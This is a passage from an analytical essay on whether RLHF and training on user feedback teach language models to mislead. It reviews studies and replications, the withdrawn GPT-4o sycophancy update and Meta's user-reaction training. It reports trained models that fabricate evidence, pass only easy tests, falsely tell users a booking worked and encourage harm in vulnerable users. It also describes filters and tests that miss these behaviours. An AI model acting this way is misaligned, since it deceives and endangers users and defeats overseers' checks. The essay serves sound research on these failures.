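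Persuasive style can be a by-product of learning to write well. Raters have good reasons to prefer answers that are clear, organized and supported by arguments. Even if training rewards these qualities only in correct answers, the policy may learn to write clearly in general. Its wrong answers will then be clear too and will convince more people, although training never rewarded a wrong answer for being convincing.

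Finally, the test items may be unusually hard to judge. Wen and colleagues gave their raters only a few minutes, for example 3 to 10, to judge each output. A high error rate may then reflect the time limit more than anything the policy learned. Using the same questions and time limit before and after training partly solves this problem, but training can also change which answers are wrong.

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, can rise even when a model misleads raters less often and none of its answers becomes more persuasive. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. Thirty of the errors are obvious, and raters approve 20% of them. The other 20 are subtle, and raters approve 60% of those. Raters therefore approve 6 + 12 = 18 of the 50 wrong answers, or 36%. Training then corrects 20 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else. Raters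 now approve 2 + 12 = 14 of the remaining 30 wrong answers, or 47%. An experimenter can detect this effect by also reporting how many wrong answers raters approve in total, and by comparing errors of similar difficulty.

If any of these explanations fully accounts for why raters are fooled, the policy should fool them about as often with the influence channel cut as with it intact. Comparing the two conditions can therefore be much more informative than observing a fooled rater, but this depends on how the experimenter cuts the channel. Giving raters the correct answers during training stops the policy from fooling them, but it also makes the training signal more accurate. The resulting policy may make fewer or different errors, and that alone could change the raters' error rate.

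Critics can object to an inference without proving that one of these alternatives is true. In *Some Methodological Issues in Experimental Economics*, Mayo (2008) argues that a critic can block an inference by pointing to a kind of flaw that commonly undermines such inferences. The experimenter then has to show that the experiment avoids the flaw, or how a better experiment could. A missing baseline is such a flaw. But Mayo doesn't allow critics to insist, however rigorous the tests, that everything would look the same if the claim were false. Once an experimenter has run a good baseline, critics have to do more than suggest that something else might explain the result.

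### The value of showing that it can happen

A researcher whose experiment has no baseline might reply that it was meant to show that ordinary training can produce a policy that fools its raters, not to isolate a cause. One well-documented case is enough to show this. It refutes a sceptic who accepts every incentive in the graph but thinks that training could never produce the behaviour, or that raters would always notice it.

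Experimental economists call a result like this an exhibit. Sugden (2005), in *Experiments as exhibits and experiments as tests*, defines an exhibit as an experimental design that reliably produces a surprising regularity, usually accompanied by an informal idea of its cause. He argues that exhibits and tests of theories need different standards of good practice.

One difference is in how researchers may search for a result. Mayo sees nothing wrong with trying many designs until one reliably produces an effect, provided the claim is about that design. In her example, researchers tested thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, on many animals before finding the effect in the New Zealand rabbit. Similarly, someone who tries twenty training setups and reports the one that fooled its raters has shown that this setup fools them, if the result replicates. They haven't shown that training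 usually has this effect, and they would mislead readers by leaving out the other nineteen setups.

Sugden also observes that successful exhibits tend to involve several causal mechanisms. This makes sense if researchers favour the designs with the largest effects. In the most striking demonstration of a fooled rater, the model may have had too little information, been fluent from the start, faced hard questions and been trained on a reward that favoured bluffing. Such a demonstration is a good way to persuade a sceptic, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much the reward contributed.

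An exhibit can still lead to a test. Mayo discusses the endowment effect, in which people who own a mug demand more money to give it up than they would have accepted in place of the mug. Two groups of economists agreed that the effect was real but disagreed about whether buyers experience the money they spend as a loss. They jointly ran an experiment where the two views predicted different prices, and they largely agreed on which view the results favoured. The equivalent for fooled raters would be to take a setup known to produce them and vary the influence channel while keeping the model, the questions and the available information the same.

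Even the claim that ordinary training can produce models that fool raters might fail, because the training might not have been ordinary. Wen and colleagues present the misleading behaviour in their study as unintended by the developers, but it could still have come from a fault that any competent developer would have fixed. In that case, the study shows only what can happen when that fault is present. The right remedy also depends on the cause. Supplying missing information should help a model that bluffs because it can't find the answer. It may do little for one that could find the answer but gets just as much reward by bluffing.

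## A study with human raters and its failed replication

In a study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues hired people to judge a language model's answers from before and after RLHF. The raters approved a larger share of the wrong answers given after RLHF than of those given before. The main dispute about the study is whether the training was ordinary. In a 2026 ICLR blog post, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that most of the reading prompts left out text the model needed.

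In earlier experiments, researchers had told models to deceive people, trained them on malicious examples, or designed rewards to be easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would begin to mislead people without such interventions.

### Tasks, models and rewards

In the reading task, the model answers a question about a long passage by picking one of two possible answers and arguing for it. The questions come from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Each question originally had four options, and Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most popular wrong one. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct.

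In the programming task, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. The program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

For the reading task, Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, was first fine-tuned on 531 example answers with arguments. For the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B was first fine-tuned on 2,148 correct programs. Both models then went through reinforcement learning with a standard algorithm, the first on 8,525 questions and the second on 2,165 programming problems.

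All the reward at this stage came from automatic scores. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one was trained on judgements of answers and arguments that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better reply.

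For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they first watched how people check programs. The people they watched wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed, and 0 otherwise. This crude score approximated human judgement well. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two raters and only 0.49 between raters and true correctness.

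### How people judged the outputs

The raters for the reading task were 35 native English speakers from the freelance marketplace Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the average person who gives feedback on a chatbot.

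The raters judged outputs from both models on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which model had produced which output. No rater saw the same question twice. In the reading task, raters had the passage and three minutes to judge each output, though reading the whole passage in that time would have required a speed of over 1,000 words a minute. In the programming task, they had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program on them. Raters earned more for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones, $3 against $1.50 in the reading task.

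Raters chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval. An unsure rater therefore counted as rejecting the output, so a wrong answer could gain approval if raters shifted only from "unsure" to "probably right".

### Results

In all three runs, approval rose and correctness hardly improved. With the general reward, correctness even fell by 1.8 percentage points.

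| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate covers all wrong verdicts, including rejections of correct outputs. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance.

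Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on items that both models got wrong. Of the 250 items, they had chosen 100 that both models got right and 100 that both got wrong, so each rate is based on about 100 items. This restriction keeps the rate from rising just because training removed the obvious errors. It works especially well for the reading task, where each question has only two options. If both models are wrong, they have picked the same answer, so any difference in approval must come from their arguments. The control is weaker for programming, because two incorrect programs can fail in quite different ways.

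The starting model's rate was 41.0% in one reading comparison and 46.7% in the other, presumably because each used its own selection of items. This difference gives a rough idea of how much such rates vary by chance, and the increases of about 24 points are much larger.

The increases were spread across most raters rather than caused by a few gullible people. Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, although with only ten programmers the last result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Raters didn't make less effort, either. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

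The raters' written comments suggest how the trained models convinced them. On the reading task, both the starting model and the trained model made up evidence. The starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model kept to one side. In an argument about open-access publishing, the trained model produced a quotation full of invented statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

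The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one pair, only the trained model's program fooled its rater, even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up reading them and relied on their own tests.

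Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. One failed detector is only weak evidence that the RLHF model had learned a style of writing that earned reward, with nothing inside it that corresponds to deceiving anyone.

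### The missing stories

Chandna and colleagues originally meant to extend the study to feedback from AI systems. They began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward, using the published code. As in the original study, the proxy reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

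The likely reason was that the code cut off each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o rated the shortened version as insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. With the full stories, it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly. Its instructions required the shortened text to make the answer unambiguous, so an excerpt that failed this strict test might still have helped a model guess a little better than chance.

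The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. Suppose two stories lead to opposite answers to the same question. If the policy picked A and gave the same argument both times, it would get the same reward for the wrong answer as for the right one. The reward could favour correct answers only to the extent that arguments for them tend to differ from arguments for incorrect ones.

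The first author of the original study told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the story followed earlier work, in which the human judges had no access to it either. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did lack the story, but they had other help. A tool checked every quotation against the text and marked the genuine ones, and judges were told to trust only those. In debates, a second model argued for the opposite answer. People who saw only the question and the options were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% after questioning a single model and 88% after a debate. Such a tool would have exposed the invented quotations that worked so well on Wen and colleagues' raters.

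Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing stories. An appendix lists the reward models' inputs without any story, but it lists the policy's inputs the same way, even though the policy received the beginning of each story. Readers could hardly have worked out from the appendix what each model received.

### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can handle at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle 128,000. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of justifying its answer afterwards, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble those in the debate study, including the marks for verified quotations.

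With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after it, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy reward also rose. During the training run, accuracy went from 36% to 70%. The 36% is below chance, probably because some responses ran out of space before stating an answer.

Since three things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues then ran an ablation that kept the new model and instructions but cut the policy's stories and again withheld them from the reward model.

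| | Stories cut for the policy and withheld from the reward model | Full stories for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | Proxy reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | Accuracy stays close to chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The ablation shows that the full stories account for most of the gain in accuracy. It also undermines the critique's claim that the reward hacking in the original training was entirely due to the missing information. Reward hacking didn't appear in the ablation even though the information was missing again, so the older model or its instructions must have contributed. Chandna and colleagues didn't change those two separately. They take the result as a sign that the original finding is fragile, which seems fair, since it disappeared after changes that should have been minor.

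Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in proxy reward accompanied by a fall in accuracy. This definition would exclude a policy that kept its accuracy at 50% but learned to argue more convincingly for its wrong answers, which is roughly what the human raters in the original study encountered. Only people judging the new outputs could show whether the wrong answers had become more persuasive, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

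The same goes for the run with full stories, where 28% of the answers were wrong. These wrong answers may have been very convincing. If raters approved 70.2% of them, as they did after the original training with the general reward, they would approve about 20 wrong ones out of 100 answers. The same calculation for the original study gives about 22 before training and 35 after it. So the fixed training could have produced arguments as persuasive as the original ones and still left people with fewer false beliefs.

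Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the training with the task-specific reward, but they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems, since its reward model was also trained without the stories. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget.

Chandna and colleagues only spot-checked the programming task. The code cut off the problem description in 30 to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have been too short for some correct solutions. A tight limit could encourage dense code, which would be a more mundane explanation for the tangled programs that raters found hard to read. Still, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result. Of the three increases in the false positive rate, the replication therefore casts the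 least doubt on the one for programming, from 29.6% to 47.9%.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues reply in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. The study was a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build with a certain problem in order to study it. They hadn't told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They reject the idea that using an exploitable reward amounts to deliberately eliciting bad behaviour, since every reward model based on human preferences is exploitable to some degree.

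They also defend the setup as realistic. Popular training software cuts long inputs short, and although leading AI companies may be able to afford training on full texts, many others can't. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may set a different threshold for it.

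The point about hurried raters is a good one, because people do often approve answers they can't check. But it justifies training a reward model without the story much better than it justifies training a policy without it. A company might well train on raters who haven't read a document, but it would have little reason to ask a model about a document and supply only the first few hundred words. Truncated inputs may be common, but truncation that removes the answer in almost nine cases out of ten would ruin most products.

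The argument over intentions matters for how widely the finding applies, but not for whether an incentive was present. That depends on what the reward responds to and what the policy can do, so the answer would be the same even if the developers had made every cut on purpose.

### Why an honest route to reward matters

The claim that training gave a model an incentive to mislead implies that the model could have earned reward honestly, and that misleading people earned at least as much reward. If the model had no honest way to earn the reward, its wrong answers mostly reflect a lack of ability.

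To illustrate this in the reading task with invented numbers, suppose the policy always finds the right answer if it has the story and guesses correctly half the time if it doesn't. A reward model with the story gives a convincing argument 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. A reward model without the story can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it gives the argument 0.75 either way. An argument that openly presents the answer as a guess gets 0.4.

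| Who has the story | Convincing argument for the right answer | Guess with a convincing argument | Guess that admits to being one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and reward model | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Reward model only | out of reach | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Policy only | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Neither | out of reach | 0.75 | 0.40 |

If both the policy and the reward model have the story, the optimal policy answers correctly. If only the reward model has it, the optimal policy guesses and argues convincingly, so half of its answers are wrong and persuasive, even though the reward is highest for correct answers. An observer who saw only the outputs might wrongly conclude that the reward favours misleading answers over correct ones. If only the policy has the story, it can answer correctly but gets no extra reward for doing so. Most questions in the original reading task were close to the last row.

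The reward is still partly to blame in that row, because it favours bluffing and penalizes candour. But an incentive to hide ignorance from a judge who is also ignorant is narrower than the one people usually have in mind when they cite the study. The task also left little room for candour, since the policy had to choose an answer and argue for it.

The models still had some room to earn reward by giving correct answers. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness, and accuracy increased in both tasks. If that run used the same shortened stories, as seems likely, the stories must have contained enough clues for some improvement, but the proxy reward did little to encourage the policy to find them.

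In programming, a correct program passes every test, including the two easiest, so it earned the full reward. A wrong program that passed the two easiest tests earned just as much. The reward therefore never favoured fooling people over solving the problem, but it gave the model no reason to do more than whichever was easier. The starting model solved only about 35% of the problems, so on many of them it may only have been able to write a wrong program that passed the two easiest tests.

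A much stronger test of the incentive would use questions that the model has been shown to be able to answer, and a rater who prefers a particular wrong answer, for instance because it is flattering. If training led the model to give that wrong answer, and to give the right one when the rater preferred that instead, inability could not explain the difference.

### Before and after training, with and without the channel

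Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, so something in the training caused the increase, but not necessarily the reward for convincing people. Practice on 8,525 questions might make a model's arguments more coherent regardless of what is rewarded.

More studies of the same kind would not remove this doubt. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compares models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark about selling products, the models also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that mislead while being literally true. These increases, together with the higher ratings, fit the incentive account, but they would also fit a general change of style during training.

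The run that rewarded true correctness is the closest thing to a baseline in Wen and colleagues' study. Raters judged 160 of the 250 questions again, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the proxy rewards. Reinforcement learning by itself evidently did much less to make wrong answers convincing, so the proxy reward must have contributed.

This comparison still falls short of a severed-channel baseline. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on which answer the model picked, not on its argument. Wen and colleagues note that the resulting arguments were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure, which counted as rejecting the answer. The comparison therefore shows that arguments become more persuasive when persuasive arguments earn reward, but it can't show whether rewarding only good arguments would have had the same effect. In the programming task, the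 true reward also required far more of the model, which changed what it learned about the task as well as about passing simple tests.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, reports a cleaner comparison for code, with automated tests in place of human raters. Two groups of runs used the same model, 250 tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. One group was rewarded using each task's original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs pass, and the other using about a hundred stricter tests. After 400 training steps, the models trained on the stricter tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks. The share of reward that went to wrong programs started at its long-run level and didn't grow. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so Zhang thinks training mostly preserved existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

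Someone who looked only at the models trained on the weak tests would have seen many rewarded wrong programs and might have concluded that training had taught the models to exploit the tests. But Zhang's models were very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues' reward was probably easier to exploit because it used the two easiest tests available. Zhang's result doesn't contradict the rise in Wen and colleagues' raters' false positive rate over training, but it suggests that a second group of runs with stricter tests would be well worth having.

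Another gap between the study and the causal prediction is that the people the model fooled had no influence on its reward. The path criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on their beliefs. Wen and colleagues instead tested whether tricks that work on a proxy carry over to people.

Wen and colleagues' policies persuaded people who had played no part in the training, even people who had the passage in front of them. Persuasiveness doesn't always transfer this way. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models trained to persuade a judge model without an opponent became more repetitive and learned arguments that convinced this judge but not other models. For anyone worried about RLHF in practice, the transfer to new people may be Wen and colleagues' most important finding, but the replication did not test it.

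The study also can't show that a model changed its raters. The raters did worse on a harder set of outputs. Wen and colleagues sum up this result by saying that RLHF "weakens humans' ability to evaluate", which wrongly suggests that the people themselves became worse judges. Each rater judged a mixture of unlabelled outputs from both models and never saw the same question twice, so any growing trust or fatigue should have affected both models about equally. The policies had already finished training and could gain nothing from any such change. The raters' errors are therefore evidence that the models exploited weaknesses people already had, such as trusting statistics and testing programs only on simple inputs. Detecting a change in the raters would have required measuring how they judged the same kind of output before and after exposure to the model.

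## Training on user approval: simulated users and a deployed chatbot

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had no influence on the model's reward, but a chatbot's users do if a company trains it on their ratings. The conversation also often contains information about the user who rates it. Companies have good reasons to train this way because user ratings are free and satisfied users tend to come back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

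### The training loop

In each round, the current model talks to simulated users, and a second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates every reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Williams and colleagues simulated feedback this way because language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally, as real users do. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, then makes the model more likely to give replies like the approved ones and less likely to give replies like the disapproved ones. The updated model starts the next round, and training continues until the ratings stop rising.

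Most runs started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The same model also simulated the users, except in one setting where it wasn't realistic enough and GPT-4o-mini was used instead. Since the users always rate the current model's replies, those replies can affect the reward through the user throughout training.

### Four settings

The conversations fell into four settings, with about 128,000 different openings between them.

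| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user is tempted to drink, steal, overspend or the like | Support for giving in to the temptation | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Replies without errors | To claim that the booking worked, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
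| Advice on actions: the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Replies that feel good; users who take the risk always enjoy it | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards the risk |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an ideology | Agreement with that ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model showed almost no problematic behaviour, apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction thought about selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and recommended keeping a close eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. Training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion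 parameters behave much worse.

The settings differ in how the reply affects the reward. The booking setting is closest to the robot hand, because the reply earns a high rating by making users falsely believe they have a ticket. Ignorance could explain the false claims in the reading task with the missing stories, but not here, because the model can see the error message. However, the model had no honest way to get a high rating, since the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about errors. The model was also told to give users a great experience, and that they wouldn't know about an error unless it told them. The untrained model had the same instructions and mostly behaved well, so the instructions alone don't explain the lying, though they may have made it easier to learn during training.

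In therapy talk, the user is not fooled in the everyday sense, because they want encouragement and get it. The reply is bad only by an outside standard, here GPT-4o-mini's judgement of how harmful it is. In the advice setting, the advice affects ratings through the user's own action. It affects whether the user takes the risk, taking the risk puts the user in a good mood, and the good mood raises the rating of later replies.

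### When only 2% of users are gameable

Williams and colleagues divided the users in therapy talk into gameable users, who can be influenced to approve of harmful replies, and non-gameable users, who can't. They did this because few people who ask a therapy chatbot for help with their drinking would reward it for recommending a drink. In the conversations about overspending, they told the rating program that gameable users want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and that non-gameable users want it to tell them not to. The chatbot didn't receive these instructions, but it did receive notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on it and non-gameable users as independent.

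Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them in harmful behaviour, while it treated everyone else properly. A calculation with invented ratings shows how little reward is at stake. Suppose each user gives 8 to the kind of reply they want and 3 to the opposite kind. If a share p of users is gameable, the average ratings are

encourage everyone: 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p

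discourage everyone: 3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p

encourage only gameable users: 8

A model that can't distinguish the two groups does better by encouraging everyone than by discouraging everyone only if more than half of users are gameable. When 2% are gameable, discouraging everyone earns 7.9, so treating the gameable users differently adds only 0.1. The incentive to do so exists at any share above zero, but it shrinks as their share falls.

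The way conversations were selected may explain why training produced a behaviour that brought such a small gain. Gameable users give low ratings when discouraged, so their conversations tend to land in the bottom sixteenth (6.25%). If the selection runs over all conversations at once, as in the published pseudocode, a group that makes up 2% of users could supply almost a third of the negative examples. Training might have taken much longer to produce the same behaviour if every conversation had been given equal weight.

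### A partial control

The two groups of users provide a comparison that the study with human raters lacked. The same model, after the same training, behaves differently towards users whose feedback follows different rules. If the training had only weakened the model's safety training or made its writing more persuasive, the model should have treated both groups worse.

Williams and colleagues also compared replies to the same user with different character traits. In one example, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take a little to get through the week's shifts. A model trained with 10% gameable users told him that he needed it when the notes gave him the traits of a gameable user, but suggested exercise or meditation when they gave him the traits of a non-gameable user.

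A language model has read many stories about gullible people who come to harm, so the word "gullible" might prompt harmful behaviour regardless of the ratings. To test this, the experimenters replaced the description with an arbitrary cue. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, so the notes might mention a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original descriptions. Liking red doesn't invite bad advice, so the model must have learned from the feedback to treat the two groups differently. Calling someone gullible may even have made the model more careful at first.

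In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with non-gameable users. In this version and the one with colours, half the users were gameable.

The 20% also shows why the control is only partial. The same model serves both groups, so feedback from one group can change how it treats the other. More importantly, neither group has a severed channel. Non-gameable users reward the model for talking them out of harmful behaviour, so the experiment compares two opposing rewards. A severed-channel baseline would need users whose ratings didn't depend on what the model told them. The starting model's good behaviour suggests that a model trained on such users would rarely encourage harm, but Williams and colleagues didn't train one.

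### Filtering, safety data and longer conversations

Two common safeguards, mixing ordinary safety training into every round and running standard tests for harmful behaviour, did less than the experimenters expected. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model still learned much of the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. Its scores improved, however, on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement), so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better. The tests were poor at detecting the harm in any case. They often showed little change after training, and none for the model that targeted 2% of users. Tests that don't include gameable users will miss behaviour that the model shows only to them.

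The other safeguard was a filter that used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. Some versions gave a simple verdict, one used a long list of principles, another scored harm from 1 to 5, and another used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter missed many of these replies even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the error.

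This change of tactics fits the incentive account well. With the filter in place, training no longer rewarded one way of avoiding the subject of the error but still rewarded another, and the model switched to that one. Something different seems to have happened in therapy conversations, where the filter removed most of the clearly harmful ones, but the model kept producing harmful replies after learning only from borderline ones.

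The main experiments rewarded one or two replies per conversation. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to 10 steps, where a model could in principle build a user's trust and exploit it later. Harm didn't increase significantly compared with the short conversations. They attribute this to unstable training and conclude that their method didn't optimize well enough over many steps. That may be right, but they offer no separate evidence that a better policy existed in the longer conversations, so we can learn little from the result about either the incentive or the effect of longer planning.

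### What the designers put in

The experimenters wrote the users' susceptibility into the simulation. The rating program rated encouragement to overspend highly because it had been instructed that the user wanted encouragement. The study can therefore show whether an ordinary training method finds a channel that exists, but not whether real people provide one. In exchanges of one or two replies, training found the channel reliably enough that the direction of the behaviour could be predicted from the incentive.

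Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, since booking tools don't always fail and people who take up smoking don't always enjoy it. They argue that at least a minority of users could plausibly give such feedback, because people like having their views confirmed, notice immediate benefits before delayed harm, and can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may also reward harmful replies on purpose. This minority can be small if 2% of users is enough.

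The argument works best for booking, because no user can see a hidden error message. For therapy talk, it requires at least a small minority of gameable users who give feedback often enough to affect training and who reveal themselves in ways the model can recognize, and the simulation guaranteed both conditions.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. The fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as paying compliments. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring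 the previous version for all users, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included fresher data, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company explained more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

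None of OpenAI's checks stopped the release. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

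The episode provides part of the evidence missing from the simulation, because it involved real people who had not been instructed to like flattery. They preferred a model that turned out to flatter them, at least in a short trial. User approval also served both as a reward signal during training and as a reason to release the resulting model. Even if the new reward signal had not contributed to the flattery, choosing between versions by how much users like them could favour flattering models.

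The withdrawal is much weaker evidence about the cause. Comparison with the previous version shows that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but OpenAI removed the whole update at once, which leaves at least two explanations. The thumbs signal may have rewarded flattery directly, or the primary signal may have lost influence and stopped restraining an existing tendency to flatter. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but it had no test for sycophancy and so couldn't tell from the results which change was responsible. Retraining the update without the thumbs signal would have helped separate the explanations, but OpenAI describes no such run and gives no figure for how much sycophancy increased.

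### Changing only the weight on users' reactions

Meta ran something closer to the missing experiment on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million examples to train a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and the predicted reaction at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

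| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in actual Love reactions | Effect on other scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | comparison group | comparison group |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small drop in helpfulness, some drop in safety |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger drop in helpfulness, similar drop in safety |

The replies became more positive and bubbly. When training put too much weight on heart reactions, the model also began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often send a heart when they end a conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. The reward model also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal.

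This experiment is much better evidence about the effect of rewarding approval than the GPT-4o episode, because it used random assignment and changed a single weight. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the predicted reaction came with its own training prompts, so the versions trained on it also trained on different conversations. Han and colleagues also didn't measure whether the replies that received hearts were more often wrong. A rise in hearts doesn't by itself show that anyone was fooled, since people may enjoy a warmer tone that can be harmless. The chatbot also couldn't earn reward in training by changing its users, because its reward model was fixed.

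### How much flattery comes before feedback training

Both explanations of the GPT-4o episode depend on how sycophantic a model is before it is trained on approval. Researchers can measure this only when a developer releases the model's intermediate versions. The earliest is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers later train it to follow instructions (instruction tuning) and train it on preferences (preference training).

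*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested each of these stages in three open model families, using three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. The second measures how often it agrees with opinions the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures how often a model giving personal advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a problem.

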